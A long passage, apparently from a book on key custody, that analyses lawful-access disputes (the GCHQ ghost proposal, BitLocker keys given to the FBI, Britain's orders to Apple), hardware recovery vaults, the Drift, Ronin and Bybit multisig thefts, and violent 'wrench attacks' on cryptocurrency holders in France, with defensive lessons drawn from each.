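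A coalition of 47 signatories rejected GCHQ's ghost proposal in a letter that Franklin and Thompson (2019, *Open Letter to GCHQ on the Threats Posed by the Ghost Proposal*) helped to coordinate. The *Coalition Letter to GCHQ on Ghost Proposal* (2019) argues that the proposal would undermine the systems people use to confirm whom they are talking to, might introduce accidental flaws and would create new opportunities for abuse.

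Levy and Robinson are right that users already trust these companies not to add strangers to their conversations, but their method also requires the companies to hide the warning. A warning in one man's browser exposed an interception that DigiNotar's staff had missed. Software that can suppress such a warning for the police can also suppress it for an intruder or a dishonest employee. The human check limits how often the method can be used, but it also creates a custodian whom someone with a false warrant could try to deceive.

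The officials make a good argument against one popular alternative, having police hack the suspect's phone. To do that, a government has to know of a flaw and keep it secret from the manufacturer, which leaves everyone else's phone open to anyone who finds the same flaw. Blaze, by contrast, thinks targeted access to people's computers has served police well enough. Both methods carry some risk for people who are not under investigation. Written testimony from Squires, then the Home Office's director of national security, shows that the British government adopted Levy and Robinson's principles for its dealings with technology companies.

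### BitLocker and the FBI

Microsoft holds keys to many of its customers' computers, though no law requires it to. Its BitLocker program encrypts the whole disk and is switched on by default on many Windows machines. If the normal way of unlocking the disk fails, the owner can type in a 48-digit recovery key. Windows can store a copy in the owner's Microsoft account in case the owner loses the key.

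In January 2026 Forbes reported that Microsoft had given the FBI the BitLocker recovery keys for three laptops. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026) reports that agents in Guam had a search warrant in an investigation of alleged fraud in the island's COVID-19 unemployment programme. Microsoft receives about 20 such requests a year. Neowin's *FBI bypasses "impenetrable" encryption using BitLocker keys supplied by Microsoft* calls this the first publicly confirmed case of Microsoft supplying the keys.

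The company had the keys and a judge had approved the search, so the FBI could obtain them through legal compulsion. It did not need to break the cipher, find a flaw in Windows or persuade the suspects to cooperate.

In the comments on *Microsoft is Giving the FBI BitLocker Keys* (Schneier, 2026), a reader signing as Vesselin Bontchev objected less to Microsoft storing the keys than to its storing them in a form it could read. Another reader replied that most people will lose a password at least once, so Microsoft has to make recovery easy.

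Stolen BitLocker recovery keys are useful only to someone who also has the computers or copies of their disks. In the Guam case, police already had the laptops. A cloud backup is more exposed if the same company holds both the encrypted data and the key.

Apple has moved away from holding similar keys for Macs. It used to let owners store a Mac's recovery key in an iCloud escrow service. Someone with the owner's account details and access to the Mac could retrieve the key, according to the Apple news site Six Colors. Apple now keeps these keys in its Passwords app, which stores its contents in iCloud Keychain, where Apple cannot read them.

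### Britain's orders to Apple

By default, Apple holds the keys to most of the data customers store in iCloud, including backups, photos and notes. In December 2022 it introduced Advanced Data Protection, an option that keeps the keys to most of this data only on the customer's devices. This is end-to-end encryption, meaning the company that carries or stores the data cannot read it. MacRumors' *Apple's Craig Federighi Discusses Expanded iCloud End-to-End Encryption* (2022) reports that Apple made the feature optional because it prevents customers from viewing their data on the iCloud website.

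In January 2025 the Home Office served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to maintain the ability to carry out later warrants. A company that receives a notice normally may not reveal it. In February Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new British customers, and in March it challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance.

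Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* uses a tribunal document from August 2025 to describe the order. The tribunal worked from "assumed facts", which let it hear the case in public without the government confirming anything. On those facts, Apple had to be able to disclose data from its cloud backup service and remove encryption "where practicable", for iCloud users anywhere in the world. The order did not itself give police anyone's data or allow bulk surveillance. Police would still need a warrant, although one warrant could cover several people in a single investigation.

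The United States objected, and Britain withdrew the worldwide demand. It then issued a second notice limited to users in Britain, which Apple challenged in July 2026. Singh's *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access* reports that the government says these powers are necessary to fight terrorism and child sexual abuse, and are subject to strict safeguards. Apple argues that any means of access would weaken security for all its customers.

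The tribunal has since ruled that the Home Office must confirm it served a notice on Apple, and rejected the claim that confirming it would damage national security. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* notes that the government can still keep some details secret and does not have to withdraw its demand. The tribunal expects a final hearing in 2027, and British users remain without the feature until then.

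The government has already obtained part of what it wanted. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* lists the kinds of data for which customers without Advanced Data Protection must rely on Apple's keys, including device backups, photographs, notes and voice memos. Apple can decrypt all of this data in response to a warrant. This required Apple only to stop offering customers a way to keep the keys from it, not to build anything new.

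The loss to the average British customer is easy to exaggerate. Nobody had this protection before December 2022, and an optional feature that makes the iCloud website less useful was unlikely to attract everyone. iMessage, FaceTime and iCloud Keychain are still end-to-end encrypted in Britain. But people with a strong reason to want the protection, such as journalists and dissidents, have lost it not only against the British police but also against foreign governments, hackers and dishonest Apple employees.

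### Apple's recovery vault

A company that cannot decrypt its customers' data has nothing useful to give to a court, a thief or a briber. It also cannot help a customer who drops her only phone in a river. Apple tries to solve both problems for iCloud Keychain with an escrow service that even its own staff are not supposed to be able to open. It works roughly as follows:

1. The phone encrypts the keychain with random keys. It puts what is needed to recover them into an escrow record, which is protected by the phone's passcode and by a key inside a group of hardware security modules (HSMs).
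2. A customer who has lost the phone signs in on a new one and types the old phone's passcode. The new phone proves to the modules that it has the right passcode without sending it to Apple.
3. The modules check the proof and vote. If a majority agree, they unwrap the record and send it to the new phone.
4. The phone uses the record to recover the random keys, then decrypts the keychain.

A six-digit passcode has only a million possible values, so a computer that could guess without limit would soon find it. The modules prevent this by counting attempts. Apple explains that after several failures the customer has to call its support staff to get more, and that after the tenth failure the modules destroy the record. For a randomly chosen passcode, the chance of guessing correctly is

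10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 100,000.

A thief who knows the owner's birthday may do a good deal better, because many people do not choose at random.

The limit also restricts what a deceived or bribed employee can do. A support agent might be talked into allowing an impostor a few more attempts, but cannot allow more than ten in total. Changing the limit would require new software in the modules, and Apple says it has destroyed the administrator cards needed to install any. If someone tries to alter the software or extract the private key, the modules delete the key. Anyone relying on the vault for recovery would then lose their passwords, but customers who still had a working device would not.

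This goes further than the arrangements for the internet's root key, because Apple's staff should have no cards left to use. But customers have to take Apple's word for it, whereas IANA works in public.

### Phones that need the owner's passcode to update

An attacker who can't change the software in Apple's vault might try to change the software on the phone. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to do something similar for the FBI, which had the locked iPhone of a man who had taken part in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The phone imposed delays between wrong passcode guesses and could erase its data after ten of them. The court told Apple to write and sign a version of its software without those limits. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case when an outside party found another way into the phone.

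Google designed a defence against this kind of order for its Pixel 2 phone, released in 2017. A separate security chip in the phone checks the passcode and protects the keys to the owner's data. The chip normally accepts new firmware, its internal software, only if someone enters the correct passcode. Google's staff can force an update without it, for instance to refurbish a returned phone, but this erases the secrets needed to decrypt the data.

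Therefore, even if a court ordered Google to sign malicious firmware, or a criminal bribed an engineer to do it, neither could use that firmware to read a phone that was already locked. Google presented the design as protection against its own insiders, but it works equally well against anyone who deceives or threatens them.

### Who is still exposed

These designs remove some custodians, but the people who write and sign a phone's ordinary software still have a great deal of power over it. Levy and Robinson list the protection of signing keys among the many things users already trust companies to do well. A malicious update to the main operating system could record the passcode as the owner types it, and Google's security chip would then accept that passcode. Apple's vault has the same weakness, and a malicious update could also send new escrow records to a different set of modules that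 don't limit guesses.

An attack of this kind would normally need the cooperation of several people, or of one person with unusual access, and it would leave a signed copy of the malicious software on the victim's phone. It also requires the owner to keep using the phone, so it does not work on a phone that police have already seized or whose owner is dead.

The people who design and build the security chips are exposed too. Destroying the administrator cards does not remove a mistake or a hidden weakness already in a module, and may make either harder to repair. If Apple's modules had a flaw like the one the Ledger researchers found in 2019, the manufacturer's engineers might be the only people who could know about it.

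The user is the easiest of the three to find. A thief can watch her type the passcode in a bar, and a caller posing as Apple support may persuade her to read it out. Removing the company's copy of the key makes these methods more attractive, because no one can then order, bribe or trick the company into supplying the data.

### The price of having no spare key

The designs protect customers best against a single theft that exposes millions of people. An intruder who copied every escrow record from Apple would still have to get past the modules by guessing each customer's passcode separately, with only ten guesses for each. This important protection does not depend on Apple's employees being unusually honest.

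The most common harm when customers hold their own keys is probably lost data. Apple's *iCloud security overview* warns that customers who manage their own recovery key, and then lose both the key and their trusted devices, can be locked out permanently. Even a recovery contact, someone chosen to help them regain access, may not be enough. There seems to be no public count of these lockouts. People must lose phones or forget codes far more often than police serve warrants on phone makers, so a design that suits a dissident may be a bad choice for someone who mainly wants to keep family photographs.

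Blocked investigations are harder to weigh. Microsoft's 20 requests a year are few for a program on so many computers, but they include only cases where investigators thought it worth asking. Some of the evidence would be available elsewhere. Fraud against an unemployment programme, for example, leaves records at banks and government offices. But evidence of child abuse may exist only on the suspect's devices, and a locked disk can then mean that police never identify the victims.

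There is a strong case for protecting passwords and other keys with designs like Apple's vault, because a thief who gets them can take over everything else a person owns online, and most people can reset a lost password. For backups and photographs, it seems reasonable to let customers decide, provided the company explains plainly who can read the data and what happens if a customer loses the key. British customers no longer have that choice for iCloud backups. Many Windows users have it without knowing, since they may never have noticed that Microsoft was keeping a copy of their key.

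## Drift Protocol, 2026: the people who approve transactions are deceived

On 1 April 2026 thieves took about $285 million from Drift using valid approvals from people entitled to give them. Drift is a digital-asset exchange where customers trade with borrowed money and lend to one another. It runs on Solana, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement. The research firm Four Pillars puts the exchange's assets just before the theft at about $309 million, so the thieves took roughly nine-tenths of them.

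Anyone who can produce the right signature can move assets on a blockchain, and no bank can reverse the payment. Owners of large sums often protect them with a multisig, a program on the blockchain that carries out a transaction only after a set number of people have signed it. Each signer has a complete private key, unlike the holders of the root key's recovery shares. Drift's multisig, called the Security Council, had five members, and any two of them could hand control of the exchange to someone else.

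### Six months as a customer

According to a background statement that Drift issued in April, a group of people approached its contributors at a large industry conference in autumn 2025 and introduced themselves as a quantitative trading firm, one that trades using mathematical models. They understood the technology, knew how Drift worked and had professional histories that contributors could verify. They joined a chat group with the contributors and discussed trading strategies there for months.

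In December and January the group set up a vault, a kind of managed fund, on the exchange. Members filled in the required form, attended working sessions, asked well-informed questions and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. Mondaq's *Drift Protocol Exploit*, a law firm's note to clients, adds that the group helped fix minor problems. Drift's contributors kept meeting members of the group at conferences in several countries until March.

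Trading firms often send partners links to software they are building, and this one did too. Drift suspects that one contributor copied a folder of code from the group, supposedly for the vault's website. A known flaw in two popular code editors could have let a hidden program run as soon as he opened the folder. A second contributor used Apple's service for testing unfinished apps to install what the group described as its wallet app. When the theft took place, the group's chat messages and malicious software vanished.

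Investigators traced the operation to North Korea, but the people at the conferences were not North Korean. Drift says North Korean groups working at this level use intermediaries for in-person meetings.

In this account, the attackers spent six months making it seem ordinary for contributors to do two small favours for a business partner, looking at its code and trying its app. They did not ask any contributor for a key or offer a bribe.

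This account comes from Drift, which called it preliminary and has a reason to emphasise how sophisticated the attackers were. index.vn's *Drift incident may qualify as civil negligence, crypto attorney says* reports lawyer Ariel Givner's view that Drift failed to take basic precautions. She thinks it should have investigated developers its staff met at conferences and kept signing keys on separate machines that nobody used for programming. Her point about separate machines is stronger. Background checks might have achieved little against people who had spent months building identities to withstand them, but a machine used only for signing should never have had a stranger's code on it. Drift did not say whether the two contributors sat on the Security Council.

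### Signatures that do not expire

A Solana transaction normally includes an identifier from a recent part of the ledger. Range's *Inside the Drift exploit* explains that the network rejects the transaction after about 90 seconds, when the identifier becomes too old. An attacker who tricks someone into signing therefore has to use the signature almost immediately.

A durable nonce removes this limit by replacing the identifier with a value stored in a special account. The transaction stays valid until someone changes that value. The feature is useful to people who sign on an offline machine and send the transaction later. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), a security firm's reconstruction from the public ledger, points out that signers can't withdraw their signatures by themselves. Whoever controls the nonce account has to change the value for them.

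Drift's first statement called this a "novel attack involving durable nonces" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). OtterSec (2025) had already warned publicly that durable-nonce transactions "can be saved and reused", in a February 2025 article on multisigs whose signers cannot see what they are signing. OtterSec had audited one of Drift's programs in 2023, but audits of this kind examine code, not how people approve transactions.

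BlockSec reconstructs the preparation as follows:

- **11 March.** The attackers withdrew funds from Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from, and used them to create a worthless token called CarbonVote Token.
- **23 March.** Four durable-nonce accounts appeared on the ledger. Two were linked to members of the Security Council and two belonged to the attackers. BlockSec infers that two members had already signed.
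- **27 March.** Drift moved the council to a new multisig because its membership was changing. The approvals that the attackers had collected became useless.
- **30 March.** Another nonce account appeared, linked to a member of the new council. BlockSec infers that the attackers again had the two approvals they needed.

On this reading, the attackers gathered four approvals, two from each council. *$285M gone*, by Blockaid, a company that sells transaction checks, notes that only one of the five signers carried over to the new council, so at least three different keys must have produced the four approvals. The attackers may have reached three people, but a ledger identifies keys, not their owners, and some members may have changed keys.

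Range reports that the move also removed the delay between approval and execution, which had typically been 24 to 72 hours. There seems to be no public evidence that the attackers arranged this. Drift had weakened its own defence five days before the theft, much as one of Anderson's bank managers had abolished a two-person rule to save money.

### How two approvals emptied the exchange

On 1 April, Drift's staff made a routine test withdrawal from the exchange's insurance fund. About a minute later, at roughly 16:05 UTC, the attackers sent the two transactions they had been saving.

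1. The first transaction created a proposal to give the attackers administrative control and recorded one member's approval.
2. The second, about two seconds later, added another member's approval. With no waiting period, the transfer took effect immediately.
3. The attackers opened a market on Drift for their worthless token. They chose a price feed that they controlled and set the exchange to accept the token at full value as security for loans. In the same transaction they raised the withdrawal limits on the main assets to about 500 trillion, which in effect abolished them.
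4. They deposited the tokens and borrowed real assets against them.

The attackers had prepared the token by putting about $500 into a small trading pool and trading with themselves until it had a price history near $1. Four Pillars observes that Drift's programs worked exactly as the auditors had verified. The programs let an administrator change all these settings at once, and the attackers now had administrator control.

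Accounts of how long the draining took differ because they cover different withdrawals. The Hacker News cites an analysis by PIF Research Labs that timed the main withdrawals at ten seconds, from 16:06:09 to 16:06:19. BlockSec timed all 31 withdrawals at about 12 minutes. Drift's team warned customers at about 18:10. According to its *Recovery plan for affected users*, Drift paused the exchange at 18:31:47, more than two hours after the attackers had finished.

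The size of the loss also depends on what is counted. BlockSec counted $285.3 million reaching the attackers' withdrawal account. Drift later itemised losses of $295.7 million, then restated the total as $295.4 million. Drift mentions that borrowers unconnected with the attackers also withdrew funds before the pause, which may explain some of the gap. Most of the stolen money was still in four wallets when Drift published its recovery plan, and exchanges were watching for it.

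### Misled signers or compromised machines

In its first statement, Drift blamed "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals" and reported no evidence that anyone had stolen a seed phrase, the list of words that can be used to rebuild a wallet's keys. BlockSec and Four Pillars concluded that the attackers had tricked members into signing. In its later statement, Drift focused instead on the two contributors' infected machines.

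Both explanations could be true. A malicious program on a member's computer can show him a harmless transaction and send a different one to the device that holds his key. He then approves the second transaction himself, and the key never leaves the device. In that case, the attackers would have used persuasion to get the program onto his computer. A more suspicious signer might have stopped a false request, but suspicion of his colleagues would not have helped if the attackers altered a genuine request on his screen.

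In April Drift attributed the theft, with "medium-high confidence", to a North Korean group that the security firm Mandiant calls UNC4736. Part of the evidence was that money used to prepare the attack came from the thieves who robbed another platform, Radiant Capital, in October 2024. Four Pillars was more cautious, because the routes by which the thieves moved the money did not quite match those used in earlier North Korean thefts. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), the original alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, repeated Drift's attribution.

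In June Drift (2026) reported that Mandiant had finished its investigation and "conclusively" attributed the attack to a different North Korean group, UNC6862, which had direct ties to others that had carried out similar thefts. Mandiant uses "UNC" labels for activity it has not yet matched to an established group, so the two names may describe people who work together. The finding supports North Korean responsibility, but the source is the victim's summary of a private investigation. Drift did not report whether the signers misread a request or had compromised machines, so the most important question for anyone designing a multisig is still open.

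### Ronin and Bybit

Two earlier thefts show that a signature threshold can offer little protection when one failure affects several custodians. Ronin, a blockchain built for the game *Axie Infinity*, needed signatures from five of nine validators to release assets to another blockchain. Validators are computers that hold keys and sign automatically. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine.

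In March 2022 attackers got into Sky Mavis's systems through one employee, who according to press reports had opened a file attached to a fake job offer. That gave them four signatures. The fifth came from a validator belonging to a separate organisation, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period in late 2021. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. The attackers took about $620 million, and nobody noticed until six days later, when a customer tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and couldn't.

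Bybit, a large exchange, lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025. Its staff wanted to make a routine transfer from a cold wallet, one whose keys stay offline. Three people had to sign, and they all used a web page supplied by the company Safe. The attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer 17 days earlier and changed the page's code so that it misled only Bybit. The page showed each signer the expected transfer but sent the signing device a transaction that replaced the program controlling the wallet.

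The signing devices were separate from the web page, but their small screens showed technical data that the signers couldn't easily interpret. Approving a transaction this way is called blind signing. Charles Guillemet is the technology chief at Ledger, which makes such devices. In Stocktwits' *$280M Drift Protocol Hack Mirrors $1.5B Bybit Breach*, he suggests that Drift's signers may also have believed they were approving a legitimate operation.

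| Case | Nominal threshold | Separate deceptions needed | Preparation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 | One employee; an old permission supplied the last signature | Unclear | About $620 million |
| Bybit, 2025 | 3 signers | One developer at a supplier; the altered page then misled all three signers | 17 days after the developer's computer was breached | About $1.5 billion |
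| Drift, 2026 | 2 of 5 | Apparently two, then two more when the council changed | About six months | $285 million to $296 million |

Of the three attacks, Drift's apparently required the most separate deceptions and yielded the least money. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the size of each loss mostly reflects how much the victim held. The cases do show that the number of signatures a rule requires is a poor guide to how many people an attacker has to fool.

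In a much larger theft in October 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, another exchange. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, the group it had also named in the Bybit case. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* reports that TRM Labs, which traces stolen cryptocurrency, concluded that Binance's own signing system signed the withdrawals for the attackers.

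That system checks and signs requests automatically, so the attackers may not have needed a person to approve any particular payment. This looks more like the DigiNotar breach, where anyone who controlled the server could use the active signing module. Binance first pointed to an engineer's laptop, then said its investigators had found other points of entry. Until it publishes a full explanation, the theft provides little evidence about how easily human approvers can be deceived.

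### Why custodians fail together

A threshold protects best when deceiving one custodian doesn't help the attacker deceive the next. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of fooling any given member of a five-person council and tries all five. If the members fail independently, the chance of getting at least two approvals is one minus the chance of getting none or exactly one:

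1 − 0.59 − 0.33 ≈ 0.08.

That is 8%, only slightly below the 10% risk of trusting one person. Requiring three approvals would cut it to about 0.9%. But if all five members rely on the same screen, and the attacker has a 10% chance of altering it, the risk is 10% whether two approvals are required or five.

Having more custodians also makes it more likely that one will recognise the approach and warn the others, which the calculation leaves out. An attacker who has to contact five people runs that risk five times. The Bybit attackers avoided it by giving all the signers the same false information without contacting any of them.

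Separate approvals also offer less protection when the approvers share an employer. Sky Mavis's four validators counted as four votes under Ronin's rule, but the company administered all of them, so an intruder who took over its systems could control all four. A manager with enough authority could have done the same.

Shared habits are harder to see. BlockSec thinks the council's move may have helped Drift's attackers, because signers expect a run of administrative requests during such a change. At another time, a strange request might have prompted a question, but all five members had the same reason to accept one that week. The supposed trading firm probably benefited from a similar effect. Each contributor who met its staff could see that colleagues already dealt with them, and may have assumed that somebody had checked.

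### Waiting periods

With a timelock, a program on the ledger holds an approved transaction for a fixed time before carrying it out. Four Pillars recommends at least 48 hours for changes to a protocol's most important settings. A timelock is useful when signers are deceived because it depends on what the transaction does, not on what their screens show. At Drift, a delay would have held the transfer of control even though two members had approved it. At Bybit, a delay on changes to the wallet's program would have held the malicious transaction while letting ordinary transfers through.

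A delay helps only if someone checks what is waiting and can cancel it. Even a day may not be enough. Drift's team took about two hours to respond publicly on 1 April, but $285 million leaving an exchange is much easier to notice than one pending change to its settings. Ronin's staff missed a completed theft for six days, so a 72-hour delay on the stolen payments would have ended three days before anyone looked. Drift now plans to combine waiting periods with automatic alerts, which is sensible, although Cloudflare's experience with certificate logs shows that people stop reading alerts when there are too many.

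Waiting periods also delay repairs. An exchange can reduce this problem by giving someone a separate emergency power to pause trading immediately but not to move assets, so a thief who gets that power could disrupt trading but not steal.

One waiting period did work in the Drift case. The attackers moved some of the money through Wormhole, a service that transfers assets between blockchains, and its controls delayed two large payments until late July. At the prices Drift listed, these payments were worth about $5.3 million, or just under 2% of the loss. The attackers sent most of the rest by faster routes.

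### Showing signers what they sign

*Drift Protocol hack using Solana durable nonces*, by the wallet software company Utila, argues that wallets should display transactions far more clearly. In Utila's view, the use of a durable nonce probably went unnoticed because the wallet did not draw attention to it. A good display would have shown Drift's signers that the transaction changed who controlled the exchange and that their signature would not expire.

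A clearer display on the same compromised computer helps little, because an attacker can falsify that too. Drift's new rules require signers to use a dedicated device and check the contents of each transaction somewhere other than the main signing program. Bybit's signers could have caught the deception with such a check if the second program had come from another supplier and they had taken the time to read what it displayed. The attackers would then have had to compromise two suppliers in the same way at the same time.

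Drift has also said it will disable durable nonces for signers. Transactions would then expire in 90 seconds, so an attacker who gets one approval would have to either lose it or put it on the public ledger immediately, where the other members could see it while he is still looking for the second.

None of this would have saved Ronin, where computers signed automatically and nobody looked at a screen. An independent display protects people who are asked to approve a transaction, but it does not help if an intruder controls the machine that signs.

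### Calling back

A call-back is an old banking precaution. Before acting on a request, the custodian phones the supposed sender on a number he already has. If someone had impersonated a Drift colleague and asked a council member to sign a document for the move, one call could have exposed the trick.

Calling a colleague to confirm would have failed at Bybit, because the signers thought they were approving a genuine transfer, which any colleague would have confirmed. To establish that they are looking at the same transaction, both people on the call need to compare its details or its hash, as the participants in IANA's ceremonies do. Even that works only if each of them gets the hash from a machine the attacker hasn't altered.

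Calling the trading firm would not have helped either, because its number led to the attackers. A call-back works only if the relationship began before the deception, and the people who robbed Drift had spent half a year building the relationship as part of the deception. Attackers who can imitate a colleague's voice make incoming calls less trustworthy, so a custodian is safer making the call himself.

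### A different council

Drift's new multisig will also include well-known people from across the Solana industry alongside Drift's own contributors, and only those who need to know will learn who the signers are. The wider membership could help prevent a failure like Ronin's, as long as no single employer controls enough votes to act alone. Keeping the names secret offers more protection against criminals who threaten signers than against those who deceive them, since the false trading firm worked alongside Drift's contributors for months and could probably have learned the names. Secrecy would also stop outsiders from checking that the signers are independent, as it would with the root key's custodians.

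## Kidnapped for a key: violence against cryptocurrency holders

Early on 21 January 2025, a gang broke into David Balland's home in Méreau, a village in central France, and drove him and his partner away in separate vehicles. Balland is a co-founder and former employee of Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, devices that store cryptocurrency keys. The kidnappers cut off one of his fingers and sent a video of it to another co-founder, Éric Larchevêque, with a ransom demand. Cryptoast's *Le dernier membre de l'organisation criminelle ayant enlevé David Balland* puts the demand at €10 million.

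Larchevêque called the police. Free Malaysia Today's *French police arrest 10 over crypto executive’s kidnapping* (2025) reports that 230 officers joined the search, including members of the GIGN, an elite hostage-rescue unit. According to Bloomberg Law's *French Crypto Startup Co-Founder Freed After Kidnapping* (2025), officers rescued Balland in Châteauroux on the Wednesday night, and his partner was freed on the Thursday. Officers had found her tied up in a car.

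ForkLog reports that investigators let Larchevêque pay part of the ransom, which kept the negotiations going and helped them trace the kidnappers. The payment was nearly €3 million, according to *Ledger Co-Founder Freed After Kidnappers Demand Crypto Ransom*. The Paris prosecutor said that almost all of it had been traced and frozen. Some of it was in USDT, a digital dollar that its issuer can freeze. Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody could have frozen a bitcoin payment in the same way. Balland later shared a screenshot of what appeared to be 27 failed attempts to withdraw the ransom money.

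Police arrested ten people within three days, and magistrates charged seven of them. In April 2025 magistrates charged two more, including a 26-year-old already in prison over another kidnapping, whom they suspect of ordering this one from his cell. Investigators traced the telephone line behind the operation to a prison in Angers, according to So Foot's *La mère de Presnel Kimpembe a été la cible d'un crypto-rapt*. In March 2026, Spanish police announced the arrest of the last fugitive. A court in Tangier has reportedly sentenced another alleged organiser to 25 years, but no official source had confirmed the sentence, according to Cryptoast's *Enlèvement crypto : un organisateur présumé condamné à 25 ans de prison*. His link to the Balland case is also only an allegation.

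Hardware wallets like the ones Balland helped develop are good at stopping hackers, but they had no bearing on this crime because the kidnappers wanted a payment that someone else could make.

### What the records contain

People in the business call violent attacks on cryptocurrency holders "wrench attacks", after a web comic in which a $5 wrench is used instead of a cyberattack to get information. *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024) describes itself as the first comprehensive study of the subject. It counted attacks in which someone used force, or threatened force or harm, to take an owner's cryptocurrency or the means of reaching it.

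The researchers took most of their cases from a list of news reports maintained by Jameson Lopp, a bitcoin security specialist. After adding a few reports from elsewhere and removing those that did not fit, they had 105 attacks between December 2014 and October 2023. They learned of 11 more attacks by interviewing ten academics and industry experts, six of whom were victims or knew one. They also searched about 110 million posts on 36 underground forums and found nothing, but Bitcointalk, a public forum, supplied three victims' accounts of being attacked.

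Burglary was the most common crime in the news reports, with 38 cases, followed by 24 kidnappings and 23 robberies. Six cases were murders. The attackers succeeded in 70 cases and failed in 28 or 29 (the paper gives both figures), a success rate of about 71% where the outcome is known. They demanded a key, a password or a device in only 30 cases. More often they wanted the victim to send the money, which required the use of a key but not a copy of it.

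The interviews suggest that the news gives a distorted picture. Victims had reported only two of the 11 attacks described in the interviews to the police. Some feared that a report would expose them as cryptocurrency owners, and others doubted that anyone would take them seriously. Friends, relatives or business partners were involved in five of the 11, compared with 11 of the 105 in the news. Blackmail and verbal abuse featured in six interview incidents, but only three news reports were mainly about blackmail. The press therefore seems to miss much of the quiet pressure from people the victim knows. But nobody can estimate the true total from these interviews, because the sample is tiny and half of it came from one academic security conference.

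Ordekian and colleagues found no relationship between a victim's experience or security awareness and the risk of attack. The finding is weak because it comes from the same small sample, but it is plausible, since knowing how to protect a computer does not help much against an armed attacker.

### Counting the French cases

France has had so many of these attacks that the authorities now count them separately. The Interior Ministry gave its first figures to the news site Cointelegraph, whose report Comben (2026), in *France Is World’s Most Dangerous Place For Bitcoiners*, wrote. Other tallies differ widely:

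| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Cases in France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior Ministry | Kidnapping, extortion, threats and violent theft on official record | 1 January to mid-August 2026 | 90 |
| National organised-crime prosecutors | Kidnappings | January to August 2026 | More than 70 |
| Gart.io, a security firm | Physical attacks | 2026, up to the same report | 73 |
| Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency | Publicly known violent incidents | To mid-2026 | 30 |

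The ministry only began keeping this record on 1 January 2026, so it has no figure for 2025. Clubic's *Crypto : un homme interpellé pour un home jacking à 900 000 euros* reports the prosecutors' count for 2025 as between 45 and 67 kidnappings, depending on the tally. More than 70 in eight months is a pace of at least 105 a year, roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times the 2025 count. The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the compilers use different definitions, periods and methods, as Lider's *Kripto napadi u Francuskoj* warns. RTL's *Dans l'enfer des cryptorapts* counts 147 kidnappings or attempts since 2023, with 88 people charged, more than ten of them minors.

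Worldwide figures are less reliable. The Blockverse's *wrench attacks in crypto* gives 72 attacks in 2025, 19 of them in France, without naming a source. That total is too low if even the lowest French tally, 45, is right. Cryptoast's *Enlèvement crypto : 10 mois à 2 ans de prison* credits France with 72% of the world's cases, but Gart.io found 66 attacks in the United States and 27 in Britain this year, which would put the French share below half. Some of the difference between countries may reflect how closely people look for attacks in each.

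Leaked data is the leading explanation for the French wave. In 2024 a tax official in the Paris area allegedly sold personal and financial details of wealthy cryptocurrency owners, and Chainalysis's records show attacks rising from late November that year. In January 2026 Waltio, a company that prepares cryptocurrency tax reports, disclosed a breach affecting about 50,000 users. Eric Jardine, head of research at Chainalysis, told Comben that a data breach was "very likely" behind the surge. Lider notes that this is unproven. The timing fits, and so does the choice of victims, since 93% of those whose residence is known lived in France.

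If Jardine is right, one insider who held no keys endangered many key holders. An expert whom Ordekian and colleagues interviewed had foreseen this, calling the identity records that exchanges must keep a "shopping list" for criminals.

### Why force works on a sole holder

An owner who keeps the only key at home can move everything in minutes without anyone's permission. Ordekian and colleagues note that, unlike a bank payment, a cryptocurrency transfer has no upper limit. Robbers can watch the money arrive on the public ledger before they leave. The payment is final, so calling the police afterwards does not reverse it. In March 2026 three men entered a couple's home in Le Chesnay, near Paris, and threatened the woman with a knife until her partner sent them bitcoin worth about €900,000. They then tied the couple up and left.

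Relatives are useful to attackers for the same reason. Relatives and acquaintances were the targets in more than 40% of the French incidents that Chainalysis recorded, compared with 25% to 30% worldwide. *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto* (Loupia, 2026) describes how five men near Le Mans held a couple and their three children for 40 minutes in January 2026 to get an access code.

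Cryptoast reports that organisers recruit people to do the physical work for only a few thousand euros. In September 2026 police arrested four people in south-eastern France. *La gendarmerie démantèle un réseau d’enlèvements liés aux cryptomonnaies* (Loupia, 2026) reports that three of them allegedly ran kidnappings from their prison cells over social media. An organiser can therefore run a kidnapping without ever meeting the victim or the attackers.

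Recruits of this kind are often incompetent. Four men who went to kidnap a couple in Paris in January 2026 failed because the building's caretaker had noticed strangers studying the list of residents weeks earlier. She called the police, who arrived within ten minutes. The three adults among them got between ten months and two years in prison.

An institution's key is usually a worse target for violence, because many such keys are valuable only while the owner believes they are safe. The KGB could read US naval messages for years because no one noticed that Walker was copying the key lists. If its agents had beaten a radio operator to get the lists, the Navy would have changed the keys as soon as it noticed he was missing. A certificate authority can likewise revoke a key. Where using a key requires a threshold of custodians, kidnappers have to seize several people before anyone notices that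 the first is missing.

Violence can still succeed against an institution when the attackers need only one theft and don't need to hide it. In December 2004 a gang in Belfast held the families of two Northern Bank officials hostage, and the officials helped it take £26.5 million from the vault. Bank managers had told Anderson that sharing a key protected them from this kind of attack, but the gang got round that by threatening both men at once. The bank later replaced its own banknotes, which made part of the haul hard to spend, whereas a cryptocurrency exchange could not have replaced stolen bitcoin.

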